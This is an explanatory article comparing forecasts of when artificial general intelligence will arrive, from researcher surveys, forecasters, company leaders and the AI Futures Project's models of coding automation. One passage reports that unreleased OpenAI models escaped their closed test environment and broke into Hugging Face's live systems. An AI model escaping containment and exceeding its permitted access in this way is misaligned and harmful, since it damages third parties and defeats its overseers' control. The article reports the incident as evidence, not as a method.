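# When will artificial general intelligence arrive? Forecasts of a year against forecasts of 2040 to 2060

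## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed threshold for it, but researchers, company leaders, professional forecasters and journalists have published dates for its arrival. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI in about a year, while large surveys of AI researchers have given it a 50% chance of arriving by dates ranging from about 2040 to 2060. These forecasts often answer different questions.

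A complete forecast gives an event, a probability and a date, and it is hard to use if any of them is missing. The headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), a news report from November, says superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". It gives an event (a stronger one than AGI) and a date, but its only indication of probability is the word "may". The headline would be true whether the chance was 2% or 60%.

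Careful forecasters give several pairs of dates and probabilities. Together the pairs trace a probability distribution, which shows how the forecaster spreads belief over all the years in which the event might happen. Here is an invented one, for a forecaster writing in December 2026:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2036 | 35% |
| 2046 | 50% |
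| 2066 | 70% |
| 2100 | 85% |

The median date is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, here 2046. The other half of the probability lies after it, including 15% beyond 2100 or on "never". The same person can truthfully tell one reporter that AGI could arrive next year and another that the median is twenty years away. 2027 is also the single most likely year, at 10%, since no later year gets more than about 3%. Another forecaster would contradict this one only by giving a different probability for the same event by the same date, for instance 50% by the end of 2027.

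A forecaster's median also moves later just because years pass without AGI. If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 10% that was on 2027 is gone and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. The new median is the year by which the old table would have reached 55%, or about 2051, five years later than the old median.

Real forecasts spread the probability of AGI over many years. In January 2023, eight members of the forecasting team Samotsvety estimated when an AI would pass a hard version of the Turing test, in which the judges try in earnest to expose the machine. Their average forecasts were a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164 (*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, 2023). Two of the eight gave no date for 90% because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving, so the 2164 date is an average of the other six. The largest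 survey of AI researchers also has a long gap between its 10% and 50% dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that beat people at every task. Newspapers cite this survey for a mid-century arrival, but its 10% chance by 2027 also supports the claim that AGI is possible next year.

Several newspapers have misreported a forecast by confusing the most likely year with the median. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts at the turn of 2026, and the newspapers reported that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date much later. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers compared its old most likely year with a new median, and that some attributed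 to Kokotajlo a model output that used the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a much smaller delay than the stories implied.

### Events that go by the name of AGI

The probability and the date at least come as numbers. The event comes in words, and the words differ a good deal.

Grace and colleagues asked about two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions require feasibility, not adoption. They sound nearly identical, but the forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

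The AI Futures Project forecasts when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses TED-AI as its definition of AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, uses a longer definition that includes a price limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives that definition.

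Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with the words "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean commentary on how anyone could grade that prediction, Lee notes that it comes with no definition. The omission is odd because the report grades its own predictions unusually strictly. It scored the previous year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them.

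| Event | Source | What has to be true | What the date assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | No stated assumption |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
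| AGI (LEAP) | Forecasting Research Institute | A commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | The event happens before 2100 |
| "AGI 2027" | Lee, on the *State of AI Report* | No definition | – |

Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence can depend on the wording of the definition. An AI that outperforms the best lawyers, physicists and programmers but cannot control a robot well enough to wire a new house would be TED-AI and could satisfy LEAP's definition. It would not be HLMI, because that definition covers every task, including wiring a house, which the researcher survey lists as a milestone. If the same AI cost ten times as much to run as the experts it replaces, it would still be TED-AI, since that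 definition doesn't include price, but it would fail LEAP's test. If a company built the system cheaply but kept it for its own use, the company could have TED-AI before LEAP's AGI existed, because LEAP's definition requires a commercial product.

Some forecasts in the table are conditional, meaning that they hold only if the assumption in the last column does. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes this explicit for TED-AI. Its forecasters had previously been unclear about it, and some of them had been setting aside the chance that governments slow AI down. A reader who thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates than theirs, even if the reader agrees with them about the technology.

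LEAP's panel estimated the chance that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median answers were 80% for the chance and 2050 for the year, with a quarter of the probability for the year falling before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Newspapers and compilations tend to report the 2050 without the 80%. Together, the two figures imply that the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). That chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is rough, because medians from two separate questions need not multiply exactly, but including the 80% certainly makes the median date later. The panel's agreement may also come some time after AGI itself.

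### Where "one year against 2040 to 2060" comes from

The contrast reached the general press largely through one web page, a running compilation of AGI predictions by Cem Dilmegani, principal analyst at the technology research firm AIMultiple. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported on the February 2025 update. It compared the 2026 date given by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with surveys that together gave even odds of AGI somewhere between 2040 and 2061. ZME Science carried similar figures and wrote of a shifting "consensus among AI researchers". *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025), in circulation that September, was also based on the compilation. By January the headline had become Popular Mechanics' *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026). Both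 versions point to the spring of 2026, so the interval shortened because time had passed, not because the forecast had changed.

The May 2025 version of AIMultiple's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, by Dilmegani, advertises 8,590 predictions. This total combines 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 answers on the forecasting site Metaculus and 12 well-known individuals. The surveys go back to 2009. The ten entries listed as survey results include a poll that did not ask for an AGI date and Microsoft's study of GPT-4's abilities, which is not a survey.

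The most quoted number in Dilmegani's compilation was wrong. Dilmegani gave 2040 as the date from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, but the page cited for it, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives 2047, as does the paper by Grace and colleagues. The 2040 date may come from one of the two ways the survey asked its question, though nothing confirms this. Respondents who had to name a year for each probability reached even odds after 17 years, in 2040, while those who had to name a probability for each year reached them after 34 years. The published 2047 combines both groups. ZME Science repeated the 2040 date, and Live Science wrote that the survey had AGI arriving "by 2040 at the latest", although the survey's date is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

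AIMultiple has since corrected the figure. The version of 9 November 2026, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, now covers 10,000 predictions and gives 2047 for the 2023 survey and a range of 2047 to 2061 for most surveys. The older lower bound had some basis, because both versions list a survey from 2012 and 2013 that put AGI at better than even odds between 2040 and 2050. Both also list a 2018 survey with a median of 2068, which is outside either range. So "about 2040 to 2060" roughly describes the survey medians over the years, but the most recent of the big researcher surveys does not belong at the early end of that range.

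The new version of AIMultiple's page introduces another error by dating the Samotsvety forecast, made in January 2023, to January 2026. Readers will therefore believe that eight forecasters looked at the AI systems of early 2026 and saw a 10% chance of AGI within the year, but the forecasters had looked at the systems of early 2023.

Neither version of the page distinguishes between the events being forecast. The surveys in the collection variously cover AI that can do every task, 90% of economically relevant tasks or 99% of paid tasks, and the page uses "AGI" and "singularity" as near synonyms. It also draws on prediction markets, including one where traders bet on a Turing test and another where they bet on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI. The chart shows a weighted average of the predictions made each year within each category, so one point can combine answers to different questions. The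 page's summary has also moved away from the survey results. According to the May 2025 summary, researchers expected AGI around 2040 and entrepreneurs expected it around 2030. The current summary gives "late 2020s and early 2030s", which is at least fourteen years before the range that the page gives for most surveys.

The press reports, more than AIMultiple, are also misleading when they set 2026 against 2040 to 2061, because this compares the earliest forecasts in a small group with the middle of a large one. Only two of the twelve individuals in the May 2025 list, Amodei and Elon Musk, had a date as early as 2026. Two other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, were listed at 2035, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber at 2050. Some heads of AI companies do expect AGI very soon and most surveyed researchers do not, but the contrast makes their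 disagreement look wider and more clear-cut than it is in the sources.

### What "consensus" can mean here

Researchers do not broadly agree on when AGI will arrive, although some reports describe a "consensus" for 2040 or 2047. Grace and colleagues obtained the 2047 figure by fitting a smooth distribution to each respondent's answers and averaging the distributions year by year. The resulting average may not match any respondent's view. For example, if one researcher is sure that AGI will come by 2030 and another is sure that it will not come before 2080, the averaged chance that it has arrived is 50% throughout the intervening years, a figure both researchers reject.

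The actual answers are less extreme, but they still vary widely. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, wrote that individuals "disagreed a lot". When asked how much they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, 46% of respondents chose "a moderate amount" and another 10% "a lot". The survey's margin of error shrank between 2022 and 2023, which Grace and colleagues attribute to a larger sample that made the average more precise, rather than to closer agreement among respondents. Small groups can also disagree after discussion, as Samotsvety's eight forecasters did when they met and still gave medians from 2034 to 2060. The mean of those medians is 2041 and their median is 2038, so the choice of average changes the result by three years.

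*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all of the panel's questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from the uncertainty within each expert's own answer and about half from disagreement between experts. The experts would therefore still be unsure even if they all agreed with one another.

Researchers and forecasters agree only broadly about when AGI will arrive. The typical LEAP expert thinks AGI will probably be recognized before 2100. The averaged answers to the researcher survey put a real chance on its arrival in the next few years and a large chance on its arrival in the second half of the century. Murphy and colleagues also report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies have been warning of.

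## Company leaders who say it is about a year away

The heads of AI companies don't agree on a date either, and their near-term predictions are mostly about different events. The wording of the main claims comes largely from eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), which reports on an August interview with Sam Altman, and *Timeline* (2026), a running list of predictions last updated in June.

| Speaker | Date of the claim | Event | Latest date implied | Source |
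|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | End of 2026 | eWeek |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By June 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | *Timeline* |
| Anthropic, headed by Dario Amodei | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners across disciplines | Early 2027 | *Timeline* |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human-level AI, if one or two more major breakthroughs come | About 2031 | *Timeline* |
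| Nathan Benaich, investor | 8 October 2026 | "AGI 2027", undefined | End of 2027 | *State of AI Report 2026* |

In early December 2026, the deadlines for the first three claims were between a few weeks and a few months away. Only Benaich's was about a year away, and Benaich doesn't run an AI company.

### OpenAI's date and its definitions

Altman gave the date to TIME magazine for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), published on 26 August. According to eWeek, he expects OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that the company would call AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But nobody outside the company needs to be able to use an internal system, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether the system meets the definition, so the forecast is partly about what OpenAI will decide to say.

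Some of the coverage left out these qualifications. The title of 新智元's Chinese report *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) means roughly "Altman's last battle! AGI delivered in four months", although a system that stays inside the company hasn't been delivered to anyone. The technology newsletter Latent Space kept "internally" in the text of *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) but dropped it from the headline.

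Eight days after the interview appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was already here. Presenting the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is not the charter's test. A model could be smarter than most people in conversation and still fail at most paid work, for instance by losing track of a project after a few days.

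Brockman was vaguer in other remarks at the same briefing, collected in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

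Altman has not settled on a date for AGI in his statements over the past two years. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". By August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. On a podcast he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", in the words of Windows Central. *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* quotes him telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and saying a few days later, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one". In July 2026 he said on another podcast that AGI was very close and that the model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold (龙玥, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). That same month he said the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans,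 had arrived, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. A month later he said AGI was four months away.

These statements can't all be literally true. They make more sense if Altman uses "AGI" for a broad range of ability and believes OpenAI is at the edge of that range or just inside it. In that case, we learn little from them about timing. The TIME statement is still the most useful because it includes a deadline.

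### Musk, Amodei and Hassabis

Musk's predicted date has moved later over time. Goldman cites an early prediction of "2025 or 2026". The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Musk expected AI to surpass the smartest human in 2026. *Timeline*'s June 2026 entry lists his prediction of AGI by the end of 2026, along with a chance of about 10% that Grok 5, the upcoming model from his company xAI, would achieve it. These predictions are consistent only if Musk expected another system to achieve AGI first. The 10% is one of the few probabilities that any of these leaders has given. *Timeline* also lists one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

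Amodei's forecast is for "powerful AI". Anthropic's official position of March 2025, as quoted in *Timeline*, was that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The term describes a country of geniuses in a data center, with intellectual performance at the level of Nobel Prize winners in many disciplines. Summaries tend to broaden it. Fortune reported the forecast in September 2025 as AI beating humans "in almost everything" by 2027, which covers much more than intellectual ability. *Timeline* describes the forecast correctly in its text but lists it under "AGI" in its table, and the AIMultiple compilation did much the same when it listed Amodei at 2026. A system that reasons well about science but can't run an office or drive a van could meet Amodei's description in early 2027 without meeting most definitions of AGI.

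Hassabis gives a longer timeline. In March 2025 he estimated five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. At a summit in India in 2026 he said "maybe within the next five years", or about 2031, if researchers make one or two more breakthroughs as large as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) or AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program). The latest date in his range has therefore moved about four years earlier, while the earliest has hardly changed. He also sets a higher standard for AGI than most, since a system would have to be able to invent Go or come up with relativity, not just play Go or explain relativity well.

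Altman and Hassabis disagree about whether AGI requires another big breakthrough. Altman told Forbes that it needs "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but no big one. A large, well-funded laboratory can more or less schedule medium-sized advances, because if one idea fails another usually works, but nobody can schedule a breakthrough as big as the Transformer. Someone who shares Altman's view can therefore reasonably name a month, while someone who shares Hassabis's view can only give a conditional range of years.

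The *State of AI Report* gives no such argument, and even the deadline for its "AGI 2027" prediction is unclear. The next edition would ordinarily grade it in October 2027, but AGI could arrive as late as 31 December and still fit the wording. Because the prediction doesn't define AGI, Benaich could mark it right based on Brockman's statement about Astra, made a month before the report came out. He could also mark it wrong under the researcher surveys' definition, regardless of progress in software.

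### Claims that have fallen due

AI Forecast Ledger grades prominent predictions about AI against dated evidence. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five, one as right and four as wrong. The right one came from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk, Amodei and Altman made three of the four wrong ones, though their three misses were not equally bad.

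Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than every human by the end of 2025 was wrong. No AI had reached that level across the range of things people do, and Musk had moved the date to 2026 before the year ended.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by September at the latest. That didn't happen, and the ledger marks the forecast as missed. Inside AI companies, though, the share later rose a long way. *Timeline* quotes an Anthropic product page that says most of the company's code now comes from its programming tool, Claude Code. It also draws on a rebuttal by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which questioned whether the figure was 90% even at Anthropic. *Timeline* concludes that AI probably writes a majority of the lines that Anthropic merges into its code, while programmers put their own productivity gains at only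 20% to 40%. A programmer who types a tenth of the lines may still decide what all of them are for, check them and fix the ones that don't work, so a forecast about lines of code can come true long before one about programmers' work.

Whether Altman's claim failed depends on how one reads it. In January 2025 he wrote that the year might bring the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to "join the workforce". He said only that this might happen, so almost no outcome could prove him wrong. Coding agents were in production use during 2025, so it happened on time if joining the workforce means that some companies give agents real work, but not if an agent has to fill a position as a new employee would. The ledger's verdict is closer to the second reading. The later evidence in *Timeline* is mixed too. Anthropic reports that a customer, the payments company Stripe, used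 Claude Code to move software from one programming language to another in four days, while independent tests kept finding that coding agents were brittle and needed a lot of human direction.

OpenAI has one success to set against these. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had aimed for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and in August he said that the company's Astra model was one. The goal had a date and concerned OpenAI's own product, and Latent Space, which usually avoids AGI dates as too ill defined to hold anyone to, called it "right on target". But OpenAI both set the target and judged that its own model had met it, and "intern" is a loose standard.

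Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, went from predicting AGI to saying it had arrived by loosening what he meant by it. In March 2024 he said it would arrive within five years and defined it as passing a set of tests about 8% better than most people, a forecast that someone could have checked in 2029. By November 2025 he was saying that AGI was "already here today" for practical purposes. On an earnings call in August 2026 he said that the industry could claim to have achieved it for many tasks, and added that nobody had agreed on what intelligence is or how to measure it. Nearly any useful system would fit these later descriptions.

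Three misses out of three is a poor record, but it probably exaggerates how bad these leaders are at forecasting. The ledger contains the most publicized predictions, which tend to be bold. Short deadlines also expire first. Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years can't fail before 2035, so it is still pending, and any tally made today will consist mostly of the most aggressive claims. The misses do show that the people with the shortest AGI timelines have been too early in predicting lesser advances a year or less ahead.

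### Whether leaders know something others don't

The usual case for taking the leaders seriously is that they watch models train, read the internal test scores and use systems months before the public does. Much of the evidence they cite comes from this early access. Brockman, explaining OpenAI's decision to focus on text models, said that such models would reach AGI and that "we have line of sight to much better models coming this year" (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). When Altman gave TIME his date, Astra was still unreleased. He expected it to be "the first model where the model actually invents new things", and TIME's reporter watched 16 AI agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem. OpenAI has also said that earlier models did a significant part of the work supervising Astra's training, which is relevant to whether AI is speeding up AI research.

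Some of the evidence comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped their closed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known beforehand that its models could do this. The breach may not be evidence for AGI, though, because breaking into computers is a single skill and AI was already strong at it. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez said the breach doesn't prove Altman's claim that the singularity has arrived.

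Outsiders can sometimes check the published evidence, and it doesn't always hold up. Huang's claim on the August earnings call came with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. Nvidia had wrapped Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in software that kept a lasting memory and steered the agent away from dead ends, which raised the score from about 30% to 100% without training a new model. Within hours François Chollet, who created the test, pointed out that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, and that clearing those is not the same as scoring 100% on the benchmark. The jump still suggests that the same model can do far more with better software around it. But 新智元 had to analyze the result to find that out, and outsiders can't do this with an unreleased model.

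Company leaders do have access to unreleased models, but this helps with some forecasts more than others. Someone who has used the next model knows roughly what the public will see in three to six months, which helps with forecasts like Pachocki's of an AI intern. It helps much less with predicting adoption. The claims about code and about agents in the workforce were largely about adoption, because they required thousands of companies to change how they work, and leaders couldn't predict that from internal test scores. Access also helps less with more distant dates, because nobody has yet seen the model after next.

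Insiders also misjudge their own companies. "We clearly had some missteps", Altman told TIME about the past year. He said OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in the early stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. On the July podcast he admitted that he might be too confident about the company's progress and its forthcoming models. People with comparable access also reach different conclusions. Hassabis could see Google DeepMind's unreleased work when he said "maybe within the next five years". If inside knowledge pointed clearly to AGI by the end of 2026, he should have seen it too, unless OpenAI was far ahead of Google or the two men meant different things by AGI. Different meanings explain at least part of the disagreement, since Hassabis requires a system that could come up with relativity.

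### Whether they gain from short dates

The standard objection is that company leaders profit from saying AGI is near. Futurism raised this objection to Altman's January 2025 statement, arguing that confidence about AGI "dovetails perfectly" with a business that needs ever more money and computing power. The sums have grown since. eWeek reports that OpenAI is preparing for a possible stock market listing by 2027 and plans to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. It also reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, at a yearly rate of more than $65 billion against about $40 billion. 新智元 ties the December date to the listing, arguing that Altman has to make his AGI claim before OpenAI goes public, or a more valuable and profitable rival will already be there. Amodei predicted "radical acceleration in 2026" while speaking at Morgan Stanley, an investment bank. Predicting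 an early date may also help with hiring, since few researchers want to join the company that will finish second, and OpenAI had lost 14 executives in 2026 by late August.

A company leader's incentive to predict AGI soon makes the prediction less informative, though not necessarily false, because the leader might have made it anyway. As an invented example, suppose an outsider gives AGI by some date a 20% chance, and thinks a leader would announce it with 90% probability if it were coming by then and 60% probability if it weren't. Hearing the announcement should raise the outsider's estimate to about 27%. If the leader had only a 10% probability of making the announcement when AGI weren't coming, the estimate should rise to about 69%. The dispute over incentives is largely about how likely leaders are to make false announcements, and their missed dates are a reason to think that probability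 isn't small.

Leaders sometimes play down expectations even when hype would serve them better. In January 2025, Altman told excited followers to cut theirs a hundredfold. Companies can also raise money without predicting that AGI is close. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, reached a valuation of $32 billion with about 20 employees and no revenue, while Sutskever argued that the age of simple scaling was ending and that the next advance would need new ways of learning. The incentive to declare AGI was arguably stronger when OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on it. Now that it doesn't, Brockman can say "I think we're there" with almost no consequences, which is why Siegler calls AGI a marketing term. Brockman therefore has less reason to mislead anyone, but also less reason to be careful.

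The strongest evidence against a purely commercial explanation is that some leaders now want to go slower. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and slowed or froze some other research. OpenAI was behind its main rival and about to sell shares, so it had little to gain from delaying the run. Altman told TIME that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". In September he argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)). Allen (2026) reported in *Axios interview* that other prominent figures in AI were warning of more ominous behavior from AI within weeks or months.

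A skeptic can answer that a company's warnings about its models also advertise them. On 3 September Altman said that "the next generation of models are going to be sobering for everybody". Four days later he told the news site Axios that with Astra anyone who wants to have a company has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* contrasts the two statements, but both present the product as extraordinarily capable. The pause is harder to dismiss because OpenAI gives something up by it. But it followed a security failure that OpenAI had to explain, and it is stronger evidence that the company considers its models dangerous than that it expects AGI by December. In April Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. That decision can be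 read the same way, since a model can be too dangerous to release without being able to do most people's jobs.

Altman's December date and Amodei's early 2027 date are what their companies expect if work continues at roughly its present pace. If governments or the companies slow that work, as some people have called for, AGI could arrive years later, even if both men were right about how close the technology was.

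## A model that extrapolates the automation of programming

The AI Futures Project publishes the whole calculation behind its forecasts, which makes them the most explicit argument for AGI within a few years. Company leaders rarely show how they arrive at a date. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after he left OpenAI in 2024. His co-author Eli Lifland ranked first in the forecasting program of RAND, an American research institute, when Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the team.

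The group argues that an AI that could do all the programming at an AI company should speed up the company's research, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. Faster research would then produce AI that can also choose the experiments, and eventually TED-AI, the group's version of AGI. Most of the group's data concern the first step, the Automated Coder (AC). A company has an AC when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

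### The length of task an AI can complete

Until August 2026 the group dated the AC with the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people do a collection of mostly software tasks and times them. It averages the times of the successful attempts, and estimates a length for tasks without timings. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and they fail more often as the tasks get longer. For each model METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which amounts to assuming that

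odds of success = (H / t)^b

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The model has even odds of completing a task of length H. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Horizons are always measured in the time a person would need, and the AI may finish in minutes.

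The horizon has grown quickly, and its growth has recently sped up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). He had thought models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but they didn't.

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon a model would need to qualify as an AC, and nobody knows. Until the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that he then cut the requirement to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

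These choices can shift the forecast by about two years. If the 80% horizon is now one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a one-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at Kokotajlo's new rate. Reaching a three-year horizon at the old rate takes 69 months. Part of the difference comes from one forecaster's impression of one model.

The shape of the curve matters even more. Doublings might get quicker as the horizon lengthens, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one year after 27 months and becomes infinite after 40. METR's data can't show whether this will happen, because its longest tasks take people only about 16 hours. The forecasters reply that they assume a hypothetical extended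 version of the benchmark, which makes the forecast coherent but doesn't supply the missing measurements. By August they considered the method's weaknesses "huge" and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

Real work may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 amounts to five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if doublings take four months, which would not rule out an early AC. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026, and if that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

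### The arithmetic of coding uplift

In August 2026 the group replaced the time horizon as its favorite measure with coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up the programmers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant interval until uplift reaches the level of an AC:

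months until AC = doubling time × log2[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and an AC at 20x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or 4.25 doublings, which is about 21 months and gives May 2028. Other inputs give very different dates:

| Inputs | Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months | Date of AC |
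|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| Low end of a METR study | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's, with the surveys' doubling time | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's, with the surveys' uplift | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
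| Kokotajlo's, with a higher bar for AC | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The model gives a date within a year only with the high inputs. For an AC to arrive in 12 months, uplift would already have to be about 4.6x with a doubling time of five months, or the doubling time would have to be 2.8 months with an uplift of 2x. The level of uplift at which an AC arrives matters much less, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds about four months. This is the method's main advantage over extrapolating the time horizon, where the choice of threshold is disputed and can move the date by years.

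Both high inputs come from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, which the AI Futures Project describes in a footnote. The median uplift was 1.25x among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users in September 2025, and the geometric mean was 4x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, in about seven months, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual capability trend, and reaching that level at the usual rate would have taken about a year.

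These two figures are weak evidence for a growth rate because they use different averages and the earlier one covers only heavy users. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so comparing the figures may understate the true growth. But a geometric mean can exceed a median if a few people report enormous gains, and that would overstate the growth.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR's newer study measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks that result is too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower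 bound. His estimate of 2x lies between the study's result and the survey's. It is close to Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x, though that figure covers all the labor in AI research, of which coding is only one part.

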